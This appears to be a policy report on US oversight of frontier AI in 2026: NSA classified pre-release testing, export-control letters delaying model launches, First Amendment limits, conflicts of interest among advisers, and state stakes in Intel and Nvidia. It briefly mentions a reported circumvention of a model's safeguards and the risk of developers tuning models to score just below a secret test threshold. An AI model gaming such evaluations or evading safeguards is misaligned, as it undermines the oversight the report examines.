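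Secrecy is a particular problem for a company that was not at the briefing. It has to decide whether to join a programme without knowing the terms, which its larger competitors helped to edit. Kristian Stout raised a similar concern on the day Trump signed the order, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). Stout welcomed the order's voluntary approach but argued that a review built on classified benchmarks could favour established firms and give future administrations too much leverage.

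### An accord, a task force and a warning

The accord that Trump and six technology leaders signed on 29 September deals with controls inside the companies, and none of its four layers gives the government access to a model. It does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. It leaves room for similar laws later. Amodei signed but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

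On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its three vice chairs lead or help lead bodies with very different interests in AI companies: Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law; Emil Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office.

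The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers security, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require developers to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would go further than the June order, which only invites them to share information. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

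Soon afterwards, Michael gave the interview in which he threatened companies that do not "cooperate". The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he spoke of using "a range of executive tools", with export controls as one example. Michael's department does not issue export licences, so he could not carry out this threat alone, but he has some influence as a vice chair of the Force.

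### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, made the charge early. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the arrangement "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, a long way from Ball politically, reached the same conclusion in August. Put together, their argument has roughly these steps:

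1. A company needs a licence in practice if the government can stop it from releasing a product and is likely to do so when officials object, whatever the law calls the arrangement.
2. The government can stop the release of a model within hours by sending an export-control letter.
3. It did so to Anthropic in June.
4. Developers have good reason to expect the same if they refuse a request, and Michael has since said as much.
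5. OpenAI behaved accordingly, by limiting GPT-5.6 when asked and opening it to the public only with the government's agreement.

The second step is weaker in law than in practice, because a court might well strike down another such letter but probably wouldn't do so in time to save a launch.

The third step needs a qualification. The June order followed a reported way round Fable's safeguards, not a refusal to join a testing programme, and Anthropic says officials had approved the launch. If they had, the episode is a poor example of punishment for releasing a model without permission. It would also leave the developer worse off than under a licensing system, where approval would normally give it some protection.

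The fifth step relies on a single launch. OpenAI may have agreed because it shared the officials' worries about hacking, or because a short delay was an easy way to earn goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted in its analysis of the order that developers would take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Companies often follow voluntary industry codes for that reason, and this does not make every such code a licence.

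The administration first points to the order's text, which disclaims any licensing requirement and counts its timetable back from the date developers "plan to release" a model, leaving the release decision to the company. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, described the approach as "collaborating with industry to balance innovation and security", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A defender can add that the Anthropic order used a separate law for a specific security concern and ended within 18 days, and that OpenAI waited less than two weeks for its broad launch. The defender could argue that these delays are short for products that might help people hack into hospitals and banks.

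That answer would be more convincing if the administration could point to a developer that had turned down a request, released its model and faced no consequences. "Licensing" seems a fair description of how the government treated the two strongest developers in June and July. It would be an exaggeration for the many companies whose models fall far below the threshold. Whether it fits the companies in between depends on terms they may not have seen.

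Ball's sharper complaint is that nobody knows how to qualify for release. He thinks even the administration could not name the safety standards that would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. An ordinary licensing law usually sets out criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, which a developer could plan around. By avoiding the word "licensing", the administration has also avoided those obligations. According to Just Security, it could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without a statute, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. A company would find it much harder to sue over a phone call asking for a favour than over a permit requirement, which gives it an order to challenge.

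### What a company would have to prove

The best legal tool against such requests is probably *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on informal coercion. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, told insurers at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with it. The justices unanimously let the claim go ahead. Under their test, the official's conduct, in context, must be reasonably understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress someone's speech.

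To decide whether a request was a threat, courts consider its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood it, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The evidence on GPT-5.6 is mixed. The government had just shown its power over OpenAI's closest rival, and Altman's "bad news" shows that the company would have preferred to launch. But nobody has published the request, and OpenAI has not said that officials mentioned any penalty. Michael did mention one publicly, but only in October, so his remark would help OpenAI much less than it would help a company that received a request later.

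A company would then have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also conclude that restricting online access to a model would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. Their paper looks for legal ways to constrain dangerous AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this obstacle.

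The officials' purpose would be the hardest thing for a company to prove. Vullo allegedly targeted the association because of what it advocated. Officials who delay a model because it can write attack programs are worried about its capabilities, and they would say they'd have the same concern about a model that never expressed an opinion. The company would need something like an email showing that officials disliked its chatbot's politics or its executives' criticism. Judge Lin had such evidence in the Pentagon case. Without it, *Vullo* offers little protection against a security request, even a heavy-handed one. The ruling would be far more useful against the abuse that the Center for American Progress fears most, a secret demand that a model give politically acceptable answers.

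OpenAI also had little reason to sue. It was able to launch within days, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A customer that lost access might be more willing to sue, as Legion LegalTech was in June, but would know even less about what the officials had said.

### An abuse that nobody would see

Selecting trusted partners also gives officials power over companies that do not build AI models. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. Favoring one company over a competitor in the same way would attract less attention.

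Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer, has built a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. The NSA decides that the model is covered. Northgate proposes 30 trusted partners, including Alder and Birch, two rival firms that protect electricity companies' computers. An official crosses out Birch, citing "security concerns". His real reason is that Birch's founder has been paying for advertisements against the administration's energy policy.

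Northgate could object, but it has no stake in Birch and its own launch depends on the same official, so it accepts the change. For the next two months, Alder uses the model to repair its customers' systems and tells Birch's customers that Birch can't offer anything similar. Several of them switch, and Birch may never find out that there was a list.

If Birch finds out, the executive order will not help it. The order does not define a trusted partner, require officials to tell a company that they have rejected it, or give the company a right to appeal. *Vullo* fits fairly well, since an official has used one company to punish another for its speech. But Birch would have to prove the official's motive, and the most it could hope to find in the file is the phrase "security concerns".

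The same phrase could also be true. The official might have intelligence that a foreign government has recruited one of Birch's engineers, which he could not share with Northgate without exposing the source. Officials had this kind of worry about the South Korean company on Anthropic's list for Mythos. An outsider cannot tell an honest exclusion from a corrupt one, so a general rule requiring officials to explain themselves publicly would not work here.

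A few modest rules would still help. Officials could publish the criteria for trusted partners and record the specific reason for each rejection, where an inspector with a security clearance could read it. The official who crossed out Birch would then have had to put a false reason in writing. The government could also name the partners once the model is on general sale, when the list is no longer much use to an attacker. None of these rules would reveal anything about the hacking tests.

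### Secret tests and the agency that runs them

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and could do so unintentionally if the questions leaked into its training data. The tests, which few civilian bodies could write, may also draw on flaws and techniques that only the NSA knows, and publishing the tests would reveal these to foreign hackers.

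Ball accepts some of this. In Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June, he called the NSA's cyber experts "quite excellent". He objects to a system in which the public does not know what the most capable models can do, while officials secretly decide who may use them. He thinks a government monopoly on such models could threaten civil liberties under any president. He also thinks secrecy leads to worse decisions, because a society works out how to handle a new technology through millions of people noticing problems and arguing about them. By his estimate, about 20 people were improvising the American system, and 15 of them did not know much about AI.

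Ball has an interest in the matter. He joined OpenAI on 6 July as head of Strategic Futures, a team working on policy for frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) announced the appointment on 18 June, eight days before he published his complaint about licensing. OpenAI would benefit from fewer delays. But Ball had criticised the order when Trump signed it, and his main demand, that Congress should take over in public, would not obviously suit a company that gets on well with the White House.

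His argument is strongest on who makes the decisions and weakest on the tests. The public can debate the framework without seeing the questions in a hacking test, just as it can debate airport security without a list of what the scanners miss. The public could learn that a model had crossed the threshold, what officials asked the developer to do and how long the restriction lasted, without learning anything that would help an attacker.

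Merve Hickok also objects in Tech Policy Press that the evaluator, the NSA, is an intelligence agency within the defence department. The NSA has an institutional conflict of interest because it attacks networks as well as defending them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review would let agencies examine a model for both attack and defence. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Because the NSA breaks into foreign systems through unrepaired flaws, it might prefer that other people wait longer for a tool that finds and repairs those flaws.

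There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model for this reason, and the June order gives the agency a competing duty to help set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing flaws. Outsiders, however, could not detect such a delay. CAISI might have provided a useful second opinion, but it can no longer publish its findings about American models and has no vote on which models are covered. The congressional intelligence committees can read classified material and could ask for the threshold, the list of covered models, and the start and end dates of each review.

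A foreign tester such as Britain's AI Security Institute could provide another check, but Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing a covered model with other governments. If it does, the NSA's classified assessment may be the only one any government makes before the model's release, and only the company will be free to describe the model to the public.

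## Officials and advisers with money in AI companies

Some of the people who decide how the US government treats AI companies own stakes in them. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to act on matters that affect their finances, but the government can grant them waivers in advance. Since 2025, President Trump has given influential roles to several investors and executives with large financial interests in AI. Their holdings are fairly well documented, unlike their motives.

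### What the law forbids

The main rule is section 208 of *Title 18*, the federal criminal code. It applies to everyone who works in the executive branch, including part-time advisers, but another section exempts the president and vice-president. An official breaks it by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also treats certain other interests as the official's own, including those of his spouse, his minor children and any organisation in which he is a partner or employee. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

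The Office of Government Ethics, which leads the executive branch's ethics programme, explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that the law applies only if there is a close causal link between the matter and the official's money. A border service official who owns shares in Northgate, the imaginary developer, can't recommend renewing the company's contract, but he can probably give a speech about the importance of AI, even if it encourages investors. Rules for a whole industry fall between these two cases, and they usually count as a particular matter if they are aimed at an identifiable group of companies.

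Prosecutors do not have to show that the official acted out of greed. He can commit the crime even if he sincerely believes that Northgate has the best product, because the law is designed so that no one has to determine his motives.

An official with a conflict of interest can stay out of the matter (recusal), sell the asset (divestment), or ask for a waiver. Recusal works well when the conflict involves one contract, but badly for an adviser whose whole job is AI policy. To get a waiver, he must fully disclose the interest, and the official responsible for his appointment, who has often just chosen him, must find in writing that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the ..." of his work.

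Part-time advisers usually serve as special government employees, who may work for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. Section 208 still applies to them, but they can keep a private job and its salary, which full-time officials generally can't.

### What David Sacks sold and kept

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. He was an unpaid special government employee. He received two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), dates both to March, although the AI waiver did not appear online until June.

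Before the White House granted Sacks the cryptocurrency waiver, he and Craft sold over $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to him personally. He kept stakes in private companies, which are harder to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for customers, made up about 2.5% of his assets and the software developer Lightning Labs about 1.1%. The White House concluded that such small shares of his wealth were unlikely to sway him. Its counsel, David Warrington, waived "any conflict of interest" in matters affecting the crypto industry generally, according to The Lever.

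A percentage is a reasonable measure of temptation, because a stake that would transform one person's life may mean little to another. But it also lets the richest advisers keep the largest stakes. The crypto holdings came to just under 3.8% of Sacks's investments, or almost $38 million for someone with $1 billion invested. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that nobody outside could check the percentage, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. The percentage also reflects little of a start-up's potential, since a stake worth 1% of someone's fortune on the day of the waiver could be worth far more after a favourable change in policy.

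Sacks sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but the Times counted 708 technology investments that he or Craft still held in November 2025, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. According to Gizmodo, the Times also found that the government paperwork described 438 of the investments as software or hardware companies, although those companies promoted their AI. The groups of 449 and 438 must overlap, since together they exceed 708.

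These figures are counts of companies and don't measure the value of Sacks's holdings. Many software firms now have some tie to AI, and his personal share of a Craft investment may be small. But recusal would have been difficult, because an adviser with interests in over 400 AI-related companies can hardly work on AI policy without affecting some of them.

In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. That comparison fits any valid waiver, since a waiver permits what would otherwise be a crime. Her stronger complaint is that these waivers lacked a rigorous, objective analysis.

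Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments "at a substantial cost to my net worth". He dismissed the Times report as an "anti-truth" hit job, according to SpaceDaily, and a spokesperson denied that he had any conflict. His friends in the industry also defended him. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he was "grateful we have him". The praise may be sincere, but Altman's company benefited from Sacks's policies. The sales are evidence in Sacks's favour, because an adviser interested only in profit would have kept his investment in xAI.

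Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts at his firm. That seems to overstate the office's role. According to the crypto waiver, the White House consulted the office but kept the decision for itself. Trump had fired the office's director about a month before that waiver. In 2026 the office told government auditors that it had received no White House waivers requiring its review since January 2025. The auditors were asking about a different group of staff, so the office's answer may not have covered Sacks, but nothing in it suggests formal approval.

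Sacks's part-time status limited how many days he could work. By 17 September 2025 the administration had been in office for 167 business days, and eight members of Congress asked him how many he had worked. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), they cited the ethics office's rule that any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser, and Craft said he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. Both statements could be true, but nobody published a count of his days.

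The evidence supports the conclusion that Sacks worked on policies affecting companies he partly owned, and that the White House allowed it based on figures the public could not check. It does not prove that he shaped policy to enrich himself. He helped write the December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and companies in his portfolio may gain from it. But many investors favor light regulation regardless of their own holdings, and Sacks had openly pushed for a single national framework. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of Sacks's fiercest opponents, said he worried less about the conflicts than about Sacks's judgment.

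The administration was also inconsistent about ties to the industry. It reportedly forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026 because he had worked for Anthropic, although nobody has suggested that the company was still paying him.

### Elon Musk and the missing records

Musk owned xAI, a developer of AI models, while he worked in the White House from January to May 2025. He was a special government employee and a senior adviser to Trump, who described him as the leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). DOGE's staff worked inside many agencies to cut spending, cancel contracts and modernise computer systems. The White House left Musk to identify his own conflicts of interest, saying he would excuse himself if he came across one.

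The obvious worry was that officials could see information about their companies' rivals. An agency's files may contain rivals' prices, technical plans or the results of investigations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives a similar example in *DOGE* (2026). A part-time official works for a company that competes for transport contracts, and a new posting would let him see sensitive data about its competitors. If the agency decides that this access would affect his finances, he can't do the new job while staying at the company unless he gets a waiver or an exemption applies.

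GAO tried to find out whether DOGE staff had completed the ordinary ethics steps. It identified 206 staff who held positions in the president's executive offices between January 2025 and January 2026, at least 27 of whom were special government employees at some point. The president's offices told GAO that DOGE staff received the same ethics training as everyone else, but the offices did not supply training records or financial disclosures and did not respond to requests for interviews. Ten other agencies had not supplied the information by late July 2026.

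Nine agencies supplied information on 64 people. The agencies had disclosure reports for 38 of them and showed that 49 had completed ethics training. The agencies that originally employed the staff may have some of the missing reports. Ethics officials or supervisors had not certified four of the 38 reports, so the review of those people's finances was unfinished.

GAO did not find that Musk broke the law, but it could not have cleared him because the White House withheld relevant records. In March and April 2025, the Office of Government Ethics asked the White House about possible problems involving Musk and other DOGE staff. The White House said it had improved its procedures, and the ethics office considered the matter closed.

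About six weeks after Musk left the government, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The timing looks awkward, but the award alone is poor evidence of favouritism because Anthropic received a contract with the same ceiling. A record of which files Musk saw and which decisions he stayed out of would be better evidence.

### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another developer, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted their help with adopting technology and recruiting technical talent, and let them keep their civilian jobs.

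Reserve officers count as special government employees while on active duty for training, so section 208 applies to them during that time. The Army said the four would stay out of projects that could financially benefit them or their companies. That commitment is easy to apply to a Palantir contract but harder to apply to general advice. Sankar could advise the Army to buy more commercial software without naming Palantir, and the company would still be likely to benefit.

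The Army could have asked the four for advice as civilians. A commission gives them military rank and subjects them to military discipline, which may make their advice more accountable. It also gives them relationships with officers who will later choose suppliers. There is no public evidence that any of the four has steered a contract, but the Army could make the arrangement easier to trust by publishing what they work on.

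### The council that will report on AI risks

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is supposed to give the president evidence-based advice from scientists and industry. The conflicts matter more there because the council is writing a report on the risks of AI for the Super Intelligence Force. That task force adopted its charter in October 2026, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

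In March 2026, Trump named his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and Sacks as co-chairs of PCAST, along with its first 13 members (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Names Tech Industry Leaders to PCAST*). Eight of the 13 have direct interests in AI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD sell the chips that AI developers need. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies sell computing equipment or services. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Sergey Brin's Google build AI models, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI companies. Two other members run nuclear energy start-ups that could sell power to data centres. The physicist John Martinis is the only member listed with a university post.

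The council members' interests differ. Huang probably gains whenever more companies train larger models. Zuckerberg and Brin might welcome a finding that mainly burdens their competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had a seat among the first members. But hardly any of the members would gain financially from a report recommending slower development. The council also started out clearly in favor of fast development. In Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, Sacks said that Trump wanted to keep "the pedal to the metal on everything tech".

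In September 2026, before the task force existed, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He may be right, but because a co-chair has publicly taken a position on the question, it is more important to include other members who have no stake in the answer.

Sacks's influence never depended much on his title. An official said in March that he would remain the president's AI and crypto adviser, while Axios reported in June that he had stepped back from daily work. Between those reports, he phoned Trump on the morning Trump called off the stricter draft of the executive order on new models. By October he was also an outside participant in the task force, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He can therefore help write the council's report and then help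 the task force interpret it.

Section 208 has a separate waiver for special government employees on advisory committees. The appointing official can grant it after finding that the need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict, even if the member's financial interest is substantial. Huang might well qualify for this waiver, although his stake in Nvidia could never be found insubstantial. A general report on AI may not count as a "particular matter", in which case no waiver is necessary.

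This looser rule makes sense for a committee that only gives advice, and Nvidia's chief executive knows things about the supply of chips that few academics do. But Congress expected to rely more on other safeguards. The law on advisory committees requires a fair balance of viewpoints, and the government must release a member's waiver to anyone who asks, apart from legally exempt details. The council can have up to 24 members, so Trump had room to add researchers who study AI failures and have no money in the industry. Publishing the members' interests and any dissents alongside the report would also help readers judge it.

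### Jobs, lobbying and election money

Officials can also benefit from AI companies after they leave government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government testing institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Caroline Zier went from the Pentagon to lead OpenAI's work on the limits of military use. Dean Ball worked at a think tank between leaving government and joining OpenAI.

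The law does little to stop such moves. Former officials can take the job, but they can never represent a company before the government on specific matters they handled personally, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Section 208 applies earlier, as soon as an official starts negotiating with a possible employer, but it doesn't cover an official who is only hoping for an offer. Strict limits would make it hard for a testing centre that pays government salaries to hire engineers, because they couldn't work in their own field afterwards.

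Lobbying is the more visible way the industry influences policy. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for months for an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Trump signed such an order in December 2025.

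Companies and their leaders put much more into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for candidates who favour light national rules. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Final spending on the November elections was probably higher than these early sums.

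Anthropic donated in support of more regulation, which is unusual for industry money. Critics could say that the company expects to cope with strict rules better than its smaller rivals. The two largest sums came from companies or people who want fewer state rules, and were more than nine times as big as Anthropic's.

Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political committee, in 2025. Sacks reportedly co-hosted a dinner in May 2025 at which guests from the crypto industry paid $1.5 million each to support a committee aligned with Trump. None of this money creates a conflict under section 208, the main ethics statute, because a campaign donation is not an official's personal investment. The statute therefore does not cover a White House adviser who helps raise millions from an industry he advises on.

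### How much of this is capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence on US policy. Agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the control of information in 9. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas economists have traditionally worried that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

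The interviews help explain how influence might work, but they are weak evidence of how much there is. The sample was small and came from universities, government and civil society, with nobody from the companies. The interviews recorded experts' beliefs and did not test whether lobbying had changed any decision. They also predate Trump's second term, the waivers and the large election committees.

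Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if the industry influenced it and the result harms the public interest. The December 2025 order seems to meet the first condition, since it followed months of lobbying and Sacks helped draft it, though Trump may have wanted it anyway. The second condition is disputed because the order's supporters think a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups and the public.

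More recent events are mixed evidence of the industry's influence over the government. The final executive order on new models gave the government less time for reviews than the draft had, as some companies wanted. But the administration soon forced Anthropic's models offline and asked OpenAI to delay a launch, which a government controlled by the industry would probably not have done. Some investors and executives clearly have unusual access, but their aims differ and they don't always get what they want.

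### Who enforces the rules

The Justice Department prosecutes violations of section 208, so a case against a White House adviser would have to come from the administration he serves. Such cases are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a data centre at Syracuse University, showed two prosecutions in the 2026 fiscal year as of August, in a government with millions of employees. The number may be low because most officials obey the law, or because nobody is looking for violations. A valid waiver also protects the adviser from prosecution in the matters it covers.

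The Office of Government Ethics writes rules and advises agencies, but each agency runs its own ethics programme, and the White House has its own ethics office. The Office of Government Ethics told GAO that it does not oversee individual employees and had not reviewed an ethics programme in the president's offices since 2023. Several administrations had refused to cooperate with such reviews, arguing that some White House units are not legally agencies. This gap in oversight therefore predates Trump's second term, but it matters more when the White House hires people with hundreds of investments.

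Inspectors general, the independent investigators inside federal agencies, would normally look into suspicious contracts and conflicts of interest. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. Those dismissed included the Pentagon's inspector general, whose office would be the natural one to examine the Pentagon's dealings with AI suppliers.

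The inspector general offices still exist, and their career staff can still investigate. But an acting or newly appointed inspector general now knows that a president can remove one unlawfully and the removal can stand. The White House Office, where both Sacks and Musk worked, has no inspector general. Congress therefore depends on GAO and its own committees for information about White House advisers. GAO's report shows how little they may get if the White House does not respond.

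### Would stricter rules keep out the experts?

The best argument for lenient rules is that the government badly needs people who understand AI, and many of them own shares in the companies where they learned about it. Sacks's role reportedly shrank before Trump took office because he would not give up Craft or work full-time. A strict rule would probably have kept him out. Wei and colleagues also accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise they lack.

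But knowing about AI is different from owning a large part of the industry. An investor may know which start-ups are growing without knowing how to test whether a model can hide what it is doing. The government can hire engineers who agree to sell their shares, pay academics to review their work, and invite executives to testify without giving them a role in decisions. It might still lose a few exceptional people, which would matter most in narrow technical jobs where perhaps a dozen people in the country have the right experience.

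A waiver is easier to defend for such a person than for a general policy adviser. The waiver could cover a single task, list the holdings with their approximate value, and expire when the task ends. An ethics official whom the White House can't dismiss at will could approve it, although Congress would have to create that protection from dismissal and the courts might not accept it.

Congress could also let special government employees postpone capital gains tax when they divest. Full-time officials who must divest can already do so if they put the money into approved investments, such as government bonds or diversified funds. The change would weaken the complaint that public service costs investors too much, and the government could then more reasonably ask special government employees to sell everything.

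## The state as part-owner of AI companies, and proposals for nationalisation

Section 208 stops an official from acting on matters that affect a company whose shares he owns, but it doesn't stop a government department from acting on matters that affect a company whose shares the department owns. The Commerce Department has held shares in Intel, an American chipmaker, since August 2025, and it licenses chip exports and runs CAISI. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all raised the idea of public ownership of shares in frontier developers, but nobody had announced such a deal by early December.

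### The Intel deal

On 22 August 2025, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, about 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, lists $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion for a programme that supplies secure chips to the military. Intel received the $5.7 billion early and was released from most of the obligations attached to it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues that this seems contrary to the spirit of the act, because the government accepted shares instead of a firm promise of new factories.

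The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids taking shares. It lets the department give financial assistance on terms the department considers appropriate, and Lawfare calls treating share purchases as assistance an expansive but not implausible reading. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* calls the legal grounds shaky. Congress explicitly authorised the 2008 rescue programme but not this purchase, and it did not adopt an amendment by Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required such stakes. The amendment's failure is weaker evidence against the purchase than it looks, since a senator could oppose compulsory stakes but accept optional ones.

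Intel was in a poor position to refuse. On 7 August Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over business ties to China, then praised him after a meeting four days later. The Commerce Department proposed the exchange on 18 August. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that a shareholder's lawsuit cites Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer warned of unpredictable consequences if the board rejected the deal. But Intel also needed the cash, so it might have accepted without pressure.

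Lawfare expected few lawsuits over such deals, because a company that has consented is unlikely to sue. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, avoided this problem by blaming Intel's board, which he says learned of the demand only two days before Intel signed. Without his lawsuit, the public might never have heard about the call. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge will hear the case on 10 December.

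Intel described the stake as passive when it announced the deal. The government has no seat on the board and no right to inside information. It must vote as the board recommends, except on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. It can buy about 5% more of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years.

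In practice the government seems to have more influence than this. Before Intel sold $20 billion of new shares in August 2026, Tan contacted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved the plan, according to a Semafor report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. The terms Intel described to investors do not mention a right of approval, but a chief executive has good reason to ask when the largest shareholder also sets the rules the company must follow. Intel's notice had warned investors about this combination of powers.

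Intel was an early example of a wider policy. Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted 41 companies with announced or completed federal stakes by November 2026, although 22 of the deals had only been announced. The Senate's defence bill would expressly allow the Pentagon to buy shares in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037. It would also require the Pentagon to show congressional committees the unredacted terms of its past investments.

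### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The government has claimed part of the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, though it has no stake in the company. Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, Nvidia can get a licence to sell certain AI chips in China only if some of the proceeds go to the government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts the government's share at an estimated 15–20%.

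This conflict of interest is more direct than the one at Intel, because the department earns money each time it approves an export that it restricts on national-security grounds. A court could strike down the arrangement, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could lose the licences even if it won.

The rule has probably raised little money so far. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the main chip involved.

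The US government has also had great influence over Nvidia without owning shares in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice-President JD Vance pressed the directors. Trump later told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia too.

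### Who proposed public shares in frontier developers

Sam Altman of OpenAI pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI*). In early June Trump told reporters that "pieces" of AI companies could go to the public.

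The Financial Times reported a more specific plan in July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman suggested that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta each give the US government 5% of their shares. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would need approval from Congress. The shares might go to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that 5% of six companies would be worth about $800 billion, though their list includes Microsoft and Nvidia and leaves out xAI.

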